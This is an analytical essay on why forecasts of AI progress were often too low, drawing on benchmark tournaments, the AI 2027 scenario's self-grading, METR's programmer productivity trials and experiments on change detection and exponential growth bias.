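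The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the spread is too uneven to be due to chance. It finds the largest gap, across all percentiles, between the share of results below a percentile and the share that should be below it. For example, if 35% of results are below the forecasters' medians when 50% should be, the gap at the median is 15 percentage points.

The test showed no evidence of bias across the 69 questions taken together, but with so few questions it could easily miss a moderate bias. Even if the questions were unrelated to each other, the largest gap would have to reach about 16 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

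Forecasts can also be well calibrated overall but biased in opposite directions on different kinds of questions. If the benchmark results were spread evenly above the 50th percentile and an equal number of results about published papers were spread evenly below it, the test would not detect either bias.

In the tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. They may have slightly overestimated the economic indicators too, but that could easily be chance. This pattern is evidence against a general reluctance to predict change. When the crowd expected too much, it was often far off, with the result more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

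Some of the overestimates, though, were on questions only partly about AI. One measure of computing power was a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations and play little part in training AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference dates than on the field's growth. The benchmark questions are the most relevant to AI's abilities, and the crowd's forecasts on those were too low.

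The forecasts were also not very good. On Metaculus' scale, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole range and higher is better, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Top forecasters and AI safety experts had answered an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions about AI. Their forecasts averaged 1.77 and showed no bias in either direction, but only 34 of those questions had been resolved.

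### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a story about the few years after its publication, with many dated, numerical predictions. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. One of the writers, Eli Lifland, had made a 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark that was far too low.

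The scenario was faster than its writers' own median forecasts. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year for such events, but they also thought there was a good chance of a much later date, which made their medians later. If a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 15% to each of the next two years, and spreads the other 45% over the decades after that, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best programmers was 2030. So real progress was likely to be slower than the scenario even if the writers' probabilities were exactly right.

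In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation, for example, had reached $500 billion by October 2025, about six months after the scenario was published. In the scenario, a leading company reached that valuation in two months, so the actual pace was roughly a third of the predicted one.

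| Measure | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The last row comes from Todd, who considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast in both years.

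Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by subject gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. Progress on METR's time horizon was slightly faster than the forecast the writers had intended, but only 66% as fast as the forecast in their published graph, which contained an error.

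A note from July 2026 raised the overall estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, events that it placed 21 months after publication would take 28 months, so AI would take over programming in mid-2027 instead of at the start of the year.

Part of the improvement may come from a change in method. For the August grading, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. These included SWE-bench Verified, where AI had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The group's biggest error in August was expecting a poll to show rising public concern about AI, when the result hadn't changed. A prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 also seems to have been wrong.

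The writers graded their own work, which gives them an obvious interest in the result, but they have published a spreadsheet of the predictions and outcomes. They also had some success as forecasters elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer, came 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey, and eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. (Lifland helped to run the survey and kept his own rank secret.)

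Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved earlier since the start of 2026. In January, his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029. In April, he moved it to mid-2028, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. By August, he had moved it to November 2027. Good forecasts shouldn't drift in one direction, so these revisions are a mild sign that the earlier dates were too late.

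A much bigger surprise came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That would put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

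The estimate is uncertain. It covers one company, METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if it is roughly right, the scenario's most important prediction had turned out to be too slow by the fall, even though the scenario had looked too fast in February.

### A trial with experienced programmers

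The clearest overestimate of AI comes from an experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience with their project. Between February and June 2025, the programmers completed 246 real tasks for METR, averaging about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used a popular code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

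The programmers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers also gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts details of the study's design and the software projects, asked them to predict the result, and offered them at least $50 for an accurate answer.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
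| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Result | +19% | 71 minutes |

A forecast that AI would make no difference would have been 19 points off. The programmers were 43 points off, and both groups of experts were nearly 60 points off. The programmers knew their own work well and predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI. After the experiment, they still believed that AI had saved them time.

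The experts had some evidence for their forecasts, because earlier experiments had found that AI sped up programming by 21% and by 56%. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, which had probably appeared many times in the AI's training data. They were a reasonable reference class, but turned out to be the wrong one for experienced people working on programs with an average of 1.1 million lines. The AI lacked information about many of these projects' unwritten rules, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time giving the AI instructions, waiting for it and checking its work.

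The slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might well help people new to a project, and that better models might soon speed up even these programmers.

A second experiment began in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why it did not give a reliable answer. Ten of the original programmers took part again, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI. For 47 new programmers, the reduction was 4%. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

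These figures probably understate the benefit. By then many programmers were unwilling to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they might have to do them without it. According to METR (2026), one programmer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part.

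METR has since tried other methods. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, because AI can change what work people take on as well as help them finish the same work sooner. The first trial makes such self-reports hard to trust. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. No one has to work without AI in this design, but the pilot covers only one task and can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

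### Which measures forecasters got wrong

| | Forecasts that were too low | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Metaculus tournament; AI Digest survey on Cybench and OSWorld | AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified |
| AI companies' revenue | AI Digest survey; *AI 2027* | None |
| Help to experienced programmers | None | Economists, machine-learning experts and the programmers |
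| Public concern | None | AI Digest survey; *AI 2027* |
| Computing power and number of papers | None | Metaculus tournament |

Forecasters mostly underestimated what AI could do on tests and overestimated how much people would benefit from it or care about it. Forecasts for the laboratory trial with beginners fit this pattern too. Some tests were exceptions, such as SWE-bench Verified and, in the 2021 contest, adversarial CIFAR-10.

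Revenue is a more serious exception. Customers spent much more than forecasters predicted, though you would expect them to spend less if AI did well on tests but was disappointing in practice. One possible explanation, suggested by the programmers' trial, is that people pay for AI because they believe it helps them, whether or not it does. Another is that AI helped many other customers more than it helped experts on huge software projects. We can't tell from the trial which explanation matters more.

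The people who expected the fastest progress predicted AI's test scores most accurately. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were close on average. *AI 2027* was too fast at first, and the leaders of AI companies have been somewhat too optimistic. None of these cases tested superforecasters as a group, but superforecasters had overestimated progress in climate technology and how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory.

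The programmers' trial also differs from the other cases because its forecasters were estimating how useful AI already was, rather than predicting change. Someone can overrate today's AI and still underrate how fast it will improve. If the first trial's average applied to the ten programmers who took part twice, AI went from adding 19% to their task times to saving 18%. The time they needed with AI, relative to working without it, would have fallen by nearly a third in less than a year. The samples are small and the second result is unreliable, but the programmers' original forecast of a 24% saving may have been wrong mainly because it was early.

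## Why the forecasts were too low

The XPT's participants underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated carbon capture. An explanation of the low AI forecasts is therefore more convincing if it also fits the high carbon capture forecasts. The seven main explanations differ on when forecasts should be too low and what would have improved them, though several may be true at once.

### Adjusting too little from the present

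Forecasters may start with the present figure and adjust it too little. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 experiments on economic decisions, in which people generally responded too weakly to the facts that should have determined their choices. In 93% of the experiments, the response was weaker when people were less sure what to do. Similarly, a forecaster who doesn't know how much a larger training budget will raise a test score might raise the forecast too little.

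If forecasters always did this, they would predict only part of the change that occurs. The share they actually predicted varied enormously:

| Forecast | Starting figure | Forecast | Result | Share of the change predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 26% |
| MATH, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 72% |
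| OSWorld, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Public concern about technology, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | nearly 900% |

If forecasters were generally reluctant to predict change, all of these shares should be below 100%. Such reluctance also fits poorly with the 2021 contestants' forecast that the MATH record would reach 52% by 2025.

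The MMLU forecast for 2023 fits much better with the idea that forecasters adjusted too little, because Hypermind's crowd took the new record into account without expecting the faster pace of progress behind it to continue.

### Using the wrong scale

Another possibility is that forecasters added percentage points when they should have worked in log-odds. The forecasts for MATH provide a good test:

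| | Score | Log-odds | Step from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, August 2021 | 6.9% | −2.60 | |
| Forecast for 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 0.67 |
| Forecast for 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 0.60 |
| Forecast for 2024 | 31% | −0.80 | 0.52 |
| Forecast for 2025 | 52% | +0.08 | 0.88 |

The result for 2022 was 50.3%, or +0.01 in log-odds. The record rose by 2.61 in one year, almost as much as the 2.68 the crowd had expected over four years.

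The steps in the last column are fairly even, so the contestants' forecast was close to steady progress in log-odds, whatever scale they had in mind. That shape was reasonable, but the predicted rate was about a quarter of the actual rate. The contestants could not have misread an earlier trend, because the MATH benchmark was new and had only one published score.

Forecasters who wrongly extrapolate in percentage points rather than log-odds should also make errors in both directions, predicting too low when scores are low and too high when they are high. If a record has just risen from 10% to 20%, adding the same number of points gives 30%, while adding the same log-odds gives 36%. If it has just risen from 70% to 80%, adding points gives 90%, while adding log-odds gives 87%.

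The AI Digest survey roughly fits this pattern. Respondents' forecasts were too low on OSWorld and Cybench, where the scores they saw were 24.5% and 35%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55% and had reached about 72% before the survey closed. But MMLU does not fit the pattern. In July 2022, someone who expected the previous year's gain to repeat would have predicted about 85% if they measured the gain in percentage points, or about 81% if they measured it in log-odds. Hypermind's median forecast was 72.5%, far below both.

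The best evidence for a scale error is Todd's admission that he underrated gains from low scores. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about three and a half times as large as one from 10% to 12%. This mistake matters most for a new benchmark on which AI scores only a few percent, as it did on FrontierMath until the end of 2024. By the time Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, the top score was well above that, so the mistake would have affected his forecasts less.

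### Failing to notice that the process has changed

A forecaster can extrapolate correctly and still be wrong if the process behind the numbers has changed. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) studied how well people notice such changes.

In the first experiment, a computer drew red and blue balls from one of two bins. It always started with a bin of mostly red balls, and before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. Forty people at the University of Chicago each watched 18 series of ten draws. After every ball, they gave the probability that the computer had switched, and they earned more for better answers. The screen always showed the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20%, and the mix of colors in each bin.

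There is a correct answer after every ball. Let p be the probability that the switch has already happened and q the chance of a switch before each draw. Let d be the number of times more likely a blue ball is to come from the blue bin than from the red one. If the bins are 90% and 10% blue, d is 9. The calculation has two steps:

1. Allow for a new switch by replacing p with p + (1 − p)q.
2. Convert the result to odds, p/(1 − p). Multiply the odds by d if the ball is blue, or divide them by d if it is red.

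The table follows this rule through two blue balls in a row:

| Probability of a switch | Rare switches, weak signals (q = 5%, d = 1.5) | Common switches, clear signals (q = 20%, d = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the first ball | 5% | 20% |
| After a blue ball | 7% | 69% |
| Just before the second ball | 12% | 75% |
| After another blue ball | 17% | 96% |

After seeing the same two balls, one observer should be fairly sure that nothing has changed and the other almost certain that something has. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) uses a similar comparison to explain people's errors. Someone who put the chance of a change at 60% in both cases would be overreacting in the first and underreacting in the second.

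People in the experiment adjusted to the settings, but not enough. When switches were most common and signals clearest, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 points, but they raised it by 12. When switches were rarest and signals weakest, it should have raised their estimate by about six points, but they raised it by two. Massey and Wu call this "system neglect", meaning that people consider the latest signal but give too little weight to the process that produced it.

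In another of their experiments, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct answer. They should have started predicting blue once the blue bin became more likely. When switches between bins were common and signals were clear, they waited until the evidence implied a 90% chance of the blue bin, on average. When switches were rare and signals were weak, they first predicted blue when the chance was only 11%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, whereas the people who gave probabilities had mostly reacted too little. System neglect is therefore a claim about which settings make people react least relative to how much they should. It is compatible with overreaction in every setting or underreaction in every setting.

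AI resembles the setting with common switches and clear signals. Researchers keep finding new training methods, and a jump from 6.9% to 50.3% is hard to dismiss as noise. Geopolitics is closer to the opposite, since governments and borders seldom change but there is frequent news of events that might change them. System neglect could therefore make the same people react too slowly to AI results and too quickly to a threatening speech. That would fit the large study of prediction markets and Metaculus, in which crowds gave too much probability to military conflict. A simple habit of expecting no change would not fit that result, because it should have made those forecasts too low.

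Applying the experiments to AI forecasts requires caution, however, because the students knew the chance of a switch, while AI forecasters have to guess how often a field changes course. A wrong guess can cause a large error even if the forecaster reasons perfectly. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, someone who believed q was 2% would reach only 65% after two blue balls, instead of 96%.

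Another mechanism might produce the same results. Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, repeated the task while scanning people's brains and found the same pattern of over- and underreaction. According to the journal's assessment of their paper, people may instead have been drawn toward the average settings of the whole experiment. Forecasters with years of practice in geopolitics might similarly expect AI to change about as often as the subjects they are used to, so a habit that works in geopolitics could cause errors about AI.

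Experience may not correct the problem quickly. Li and colleagues gave each of 240 students 20 series with the same settings and told them after every series when the switch had happened. System neglect declined only modestly, and average earnings did not improve. Students did learn in some settings with clear signals, which is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters, who also get clear results but have to wait months for them.

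Slow detection cannot explain the first MATH miss, because contestants made their forecasts before there was any jump to notice. It explains the 2023 MMLU forecast much better, and it also matches Todd's habit of forecasting halfway between the old and new rates of progress.

A forecast between a slower and a faster rate can be sensible, though. Suppose a record has been rising by either 6 or 18 points a year, and a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the faster rate is the real one. The average forecast is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 6, or 13.2 points, which will be too low if the faster rate continues and too high if it doesn't. One low forecast shows only that the forecaster was unsure. A forecaster who is too slow to detect change would make such compromise forecasts repeatedly, and AI would keep progressing at the faster rate.

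After OpenAI announced o3, the median FrontierMath forecast in the AI Digest survey went from too low to too high, so respondents reacted quickly when they had a clear signal. Different people may have responded before and after the announcement, but people who reacted too slowly to o3 would not have overshot.

### Misjudging growth that compounds

Some quantities that drive AI progress grow by a roughly constant percentage, and people are bad at predicting such growth. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before. People's predictions for later numbers were far too low.

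Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the model that fit these answers. In it, people correctly multiplied by the same factor at every step, but that factor typically reflected less than a fifth of the true growth rate. Someone who captured exactly a fifth of that rate would multiply by 1.22 instead of 2.72. Starting from 148, they would reach about 330 after four steps, while the correct answer is about 8,100.

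Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students in Leiden 20 seconds per problem to forecast growth from three, five or seven numbers covering the same stretch. Students who saw more numbers made lower and less accurate forecasts. For the stretch from 3 to 148, the equations Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the answers imply a typical prediction of about 780 from three numbers, 440 from five and 320 from seven. They suspected that people judge growth by the first few differences between numbers, which shrink as the numbers get closer together. If this carries over to AI, a company's progress may look slower when it releases many small improvements than when it releases a few large ones.

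Later work found the same error during a real epidemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* asked people in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their answers were close to a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that the error occurs even among people with an advanced mathematical education.

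The way growth is described makes a big difference. *Intuition and exponential growth* gave people the same epidemic either as a daily growth rate or as a doubling time:

| Speed of the epidemic | Underestimated it when told the growth rate | Underestimated it when told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 65% | 41% |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 90% | 67% |

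For the faster epidemic, the correct answer was close to a million cases. The median answer was 15,000 among people who saw the growth rate and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene tested 521 people for *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022). Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. A logarithmic scale and mathematical knowledge reduced the error. According to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people also do much better with quantities that shrink. A forecaster could use this by tracking the share of questions that AI gets wrong. On MMLU, that share fell from about 50% to 32.5% in the contest's first year, and another fall by the same proportion would have left 21% wrong and 79% right.

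If misjudged compounding were the main cause of the low AI forecasts, the largest errors should be in quantities that compound. The evidence is mixed. In the XPT, superforecasters expected spending on the largest training experiments to grow much more slowly than Epoch AI expected. This looks like the error seen in laboratory studies, although some superforecasters may have deliberately assumed a slowdown. Experts and superforecasters predicted that METR's time horizon would double about every seven months until the end of 2026. That is already fast growth, and the question encouraged people to think about doubling.

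The case of AI companies' revenue is somewhere in between. Epoch AI read the 33 explanations that respondents to the AI Digest survey gave for their revenue forecasts. Many multiplied current revenue by two or three, so they understood that it was compounding. Like the people in the 1975 experiment, they used the right rule with too low a growth rate, but their rate was much closer to the actual one.

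Errors from misjudged compounding should also grow as forecasts look further ahead. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no strong evidence that forecasts two years ahead were less accurate than those less than a year ahead. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because there were only 69 questions and many were about quantities that hardly compound.

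### Slow comparisons and missing knowledge

Forecasters may also have started from reference classes in which change was slow. For a new AI test, they could instead have looked at how quickly AI improved on earlier tests. On LAMBADA, a 2016 test in which a program must supply the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% in about a year. This rise of 2.50 in log-odds is almost the same as the first year's rise on MATH. A contestant who had expected MATH scores to rise as fast as LAMBADA scores would have predicted about 47%.

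In 2021, LAMBADA was a reason to give a score near 50% a much higher probability than the tiny one forecasters gave it. However, it is easy to find a close comparison once you know the result, and AI improved much more slowly on many other tests.

The low forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems often relied on the past rate of one solution in 25 years, which mathematicians achieved without capable AI. The economists and machine-learning experts who overestimated how much AI helped programmers made the opposite mistake by relying on experiments with much simpler tasks. A poor choice of reference class can therefore explain both forecasts that were too low and forecasts that were too high, which few of the other explanations can do.

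The wrong choice of reference class can be used to explain almost any missed forecast afterward, which makes it a weaker explanation. It also overlaps with status quo bias, since forecasters who repeatedly choose the slowest of several reasonable comparisons may do so because they expect little change.

Better technical knowledge might have led some forecasters to better comparisons, but it doesn't seem to be the main difference between them, because experts didn't consistently do better than generalists. Steinhardt's knowledge of existing models helped him do much better than Hypermind's crowd on MMLU, while many superforecasters in the XPT seem at first not to have heard of Minerva. Experts also did better than generalists in the XPT's forecasts of AI tests, but the two groups mostly agreed on the LEAP panel. Machine-learning experts did no better than economists at predicting the programmers'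 trial. When AI researchers were surveyed in December 2024 about when a famous open mathematical problem would be solved, their median date was decades too late.

A forecaster can understand how AI works without knowing how to turn that knowledge into a numerical forecast. In March 2025, Todd argued that the four main sources of AI progress would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He also listed what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, and by his own count, he underestimated the pace of progress on about half of the items.

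### Progress that outsiders could not see

The remaining explanation is that companies made faster progress than anyone outside them could have predicted. Minerva's score can be divided into steps to see where the progress came from:

| Source of the gain | Change in the MATH score | Change in log-odds | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger general-purpose model | 6.9% to 8.8% | 0.26 | 10% |
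| Mathematical training material | 8.8% to 33.6% | 1.66 | 63% |
| Voting among 64 attempts | 33.6% to 50.3% | 0.69 | 27% |

A contestant in August 2021 could have predicted the larger model from public information. The other 90% depended on what Google's researchers did over the following months, and even they may not have known how well it would work.

Underestimating spending probably matters less than underestimating new methods. Suppose superforecasters in 2022 expected spending to grow by 11% a year for two years, and it actually grew by 91% a year. Spending would then have been about three times what they expected. In Google's measurements, doubling the size of PaLM raised its log-odds on MATH by about 0.3. Even if all the extra money had gone into larger models, the log-odds would have risen by only about 0.5, enough to raise the record from 50.3% to 62%, whereas it actually reached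 94.8%. This is a rough calculation from one family of models, but the gap is so large that even a considerable error would probably not change the conclusion.

Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament also seem to have underestimated how much ability developers would get out of computing power. They overestimated computing power but underestimated benchmark scores. If they had simply failed to foresee how much computing power AI would have, both forecasts should have been too low. However, not all of the computing questions were about AI.

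Secrecy is an even weaker excuse for repeated errors. A forecaster can't know how an unreleased model scores, but can know that companies usually have an unreleased model, as OpenAI did during both the XPT and the virology survey. A forecaster who noticed this pattern should have raised each forecast a little to allow for unannounced results. Their forecasts would then have been about as likely to be too high as too low.

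### Comparing the explanations

The table shows how well each explanation fits three low forecasts, and whether it can also account for forecasts that were too high:

| Explanation | MATH, 2022 | MMLU, 2023 | FrontierMath, 2026 | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment from the present | Partly, but the crowd expected a large rise by 2025 | Yes | Possibly | No |
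| Wrong scale | No, there was only one past score | No, both scales gave over 80% | Partly | Partly, for SWE-bench Verified |
| Slow detection of a changed process | No, the jump had not happened yet | Yes | Yes, by Todd's account | Possibly, if people overreacted to weak signals |
| Misjudged compounding | No | No | Partly | No |
| Slow reference class | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if the class was too fast |
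| Missing technical knowledge | Partly | Yes | Unlikely, since experts were also too low | No, experts made the same error |
| Progress outsiders could not see | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

The first MATH miss and the MMLU miss a year later seem to have had different causes. In 2021 contestants had one score, no trend and no way of knowing what Google would try, so their forecast is weak evidence of how they respond to change. By the summer of 2022 they had seen the MMLU record jump, yet their median was below what two existing models could have reached together. Missing information can explain only part of that error. This is the clearest case of forecasters having good evidence of rapid change but predicting much less.

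But that forecast came from Hypermind's open crowd, whose members may have left old forecasts in place, and the Metaculus community did well on the same benchmark. Nobody asked superforecasters for a 2023 score. The closest evidence about them is their final MMLU forecast for 2024, made in October 2022, which gave the eventual result only a 7.2% probability. Anyone could have looked up the record score and its recent rise at the time, but it isn't clear how many superforecasters did. The virology forecasts are even less useful here, because participants may not have known how well either AI or virologists performed.

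Comparing the same people across subjects would be more informative. If a habit learned in geopolitics causes the AI errors, the superforecasters who lean most toward "no" on geopolitical questions should also give the lowest AI forecasts, even when compared with others who know as much about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has both kinds of forecast from many of the same people, since the XPT included questions on nuclear weapons as well as AI. But its published comparisons are between groups, so they cannot show whether the same individuals were too cautious about both subjects.

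To investigate further, researchers could randomly give some superforecasters only a benchmark's name, others its current record, and others the full history of scores in log-odds. If the forecasts became accurate once people had the history, the problem would have been missing information. If they stayed too low, some resistance to predicting change would be a more likely explanation. Another group could see the same history without being told that it was about AI. Higher forecasts from that group would suggest that people discount rapid progress when they know it is in AI, while equally low forecasts would suggest a more general problem with extending trends.

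The experiment would also need forecasts on the same questions from employees of AI companies, who know about unreleased models. Comparing their forecasts with those of outsiders would show how much of the error comes from secrecy. Some of LEAP's experts worked at such companies when the panel began, so the institute may already have enough forecasts for a rough comparison.

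## Whether the misses show a systematic bias

To explain why forecasts were too low is to assume that the errors have a pattern. The XPT is a good place to check this, because its organizers wrote the questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to what AI achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and at the olympiad. If the four results had nothing to do with one another, the chance of all four would be

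0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. The experts' probabilities of 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6% multiply to about 2 in 1,000. These figures look damning, but they greatly overstate the evidence.

### One advance behind four results

Multiplying the probabilities of the four results would give the chance of all four happening only if the results were unrelated, but better language models were behind all of them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that language models will improve very fast, is certain that this would produce all four results, and thinks nothing else could produce any of them. Each result then has a 10% chance, and so does the whole set, whereas multiplying would give 1 in 10,000.

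The chance that several events all happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so even with complete dependence it would be at most 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts'. The right number is probably between those for independence and complete dependence. Epoch AI notes that models that do well on FrontierMath and OSWorld also tend to do well on the AI Digest survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying ability. But the olympiad gold came more than six months after the deadline for the other three XPT questions and required written proofs, so it didn't merely repeat the earlier results.

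Forecasters may have underrated how closely progress on one test is linked to progress on another. Shortly after Minerva raised the MATH record in 2022, a reader of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* was surprised that Metaculus' forecast date for olympiad gold had hardly moved. Anyone who thought the same advance could bring success on both tests should have predicted an earlier date.

The XPT figures also describe groups, and multiplying them can give a number that no member would have accepted. Suppose half of a group gives each of four results a 20% chance and the other half gives each 0%. The group's average for each result is 10%, and multiplying the four averages gives 1 in 10,000. But the first half would give all four together a 16 in 10,000 chance, even if they treated the results as independent, so the average of the members' own figures is 8 in 10,000. Multiplying medians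 has a different problem, because the median forecaster may change from one question to the next.

### How unusual the product is

The product of the four probabilities is misleading even for unrelated questions. Each figure appears to be the probability of a result at least as good as the one AI achieved, so it would nearly always have been below 100%, whatever AI had done. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The product of four unrelated figures like this has a median of about 2.5%, which is the right benchmark for the experts' 0.2%.

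The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a standard way to make the comparison. Call the product m, and let L be −ln m. A calibrated forecaster will get a product of m or lower with probability

m × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6)

If the four results instead always land at the same percentile, the probability is the fourth root of m.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the four probabilities | 0.003% | 0.2% |
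| Chance that a calibrated group gets a product this low, if the results are unrelated | 0.8% | 13% |
| The same chance, if the results move in lockstep | 7% | 21% |

A well-calibrated group would have between a 1 in 8 and a 1 in 5 chance of doing as badly as the experts, so the experts' misses are hardly evidence of bias. It would have between a 1 in 130 and a 1 in 13 chance of doing as badly as the superforecasters. That is a reason to suspect that the superforecasters' AI forecasts were too low, but a much weaker one than a chance of 3 in 100,000 would be.

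### A low center or a narrow range

A result far up in a forecaster's distribution can mean that the range was too narrow or that the median was too low. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 45% and a 95th percentile of 50%, while another has a median of 20% and the same 95th percentile. If the score turns out to be 50%, both gave a 5% chance to a score at least that high. The first forecaster's median was nearly right but the range was far too narrow, while the second expressed more uncertainty around a median that was too low.

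Telling these errors apart requires a collection of results. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, explains that a plot of the results' percentiles is U-shaped if the ranges are too narrow and lopsided if the forecasts are systematically biased. The table shows what to expect if both forecasts and results follow bell curves. In the second row, the forecast's center is too low by one standard deviation of the forecast. In the third, the results vary twice as much as the forecaster expected.

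| Forecaster's error | Below 10th percentile | 10th to 50th | 50th to 90th | Above 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Center too low | 1% | 15% | 45% | 39% |
| Range too narrow | 26% | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| Both | 13% | 18% | 25% | 44% |

The low end of the table is the most informative because the two errors differ most there. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes software for scoring forecasts, cautions that a large penalty for predicting too low does not by itself prove bias, since one huge surprise could produce such a penalty.

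The XPT results fell at about the 79th, 75th, 57th and 91st percentiles of the experts' forecasts. All four were above the median but none was in the top 5%, which looks more like forecasts centered too low than forecasts with too narrow a range. If the median were well placed, four independent results would all land above it one time in 16, and four perfectly correlated results would do so half the time.

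Dependence also makes the two errors harder to tell apart. If a single advance raises every score in the same year, a forecaster whose ranges are too narrow will see all the results land at the top, just like a forecaster whose center is too low. The U shape appears only after some disappointing years add results at the bottom. Several years of forecasts therefore separate the two errors much better than many forecasts for one year.

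### Which results get counted

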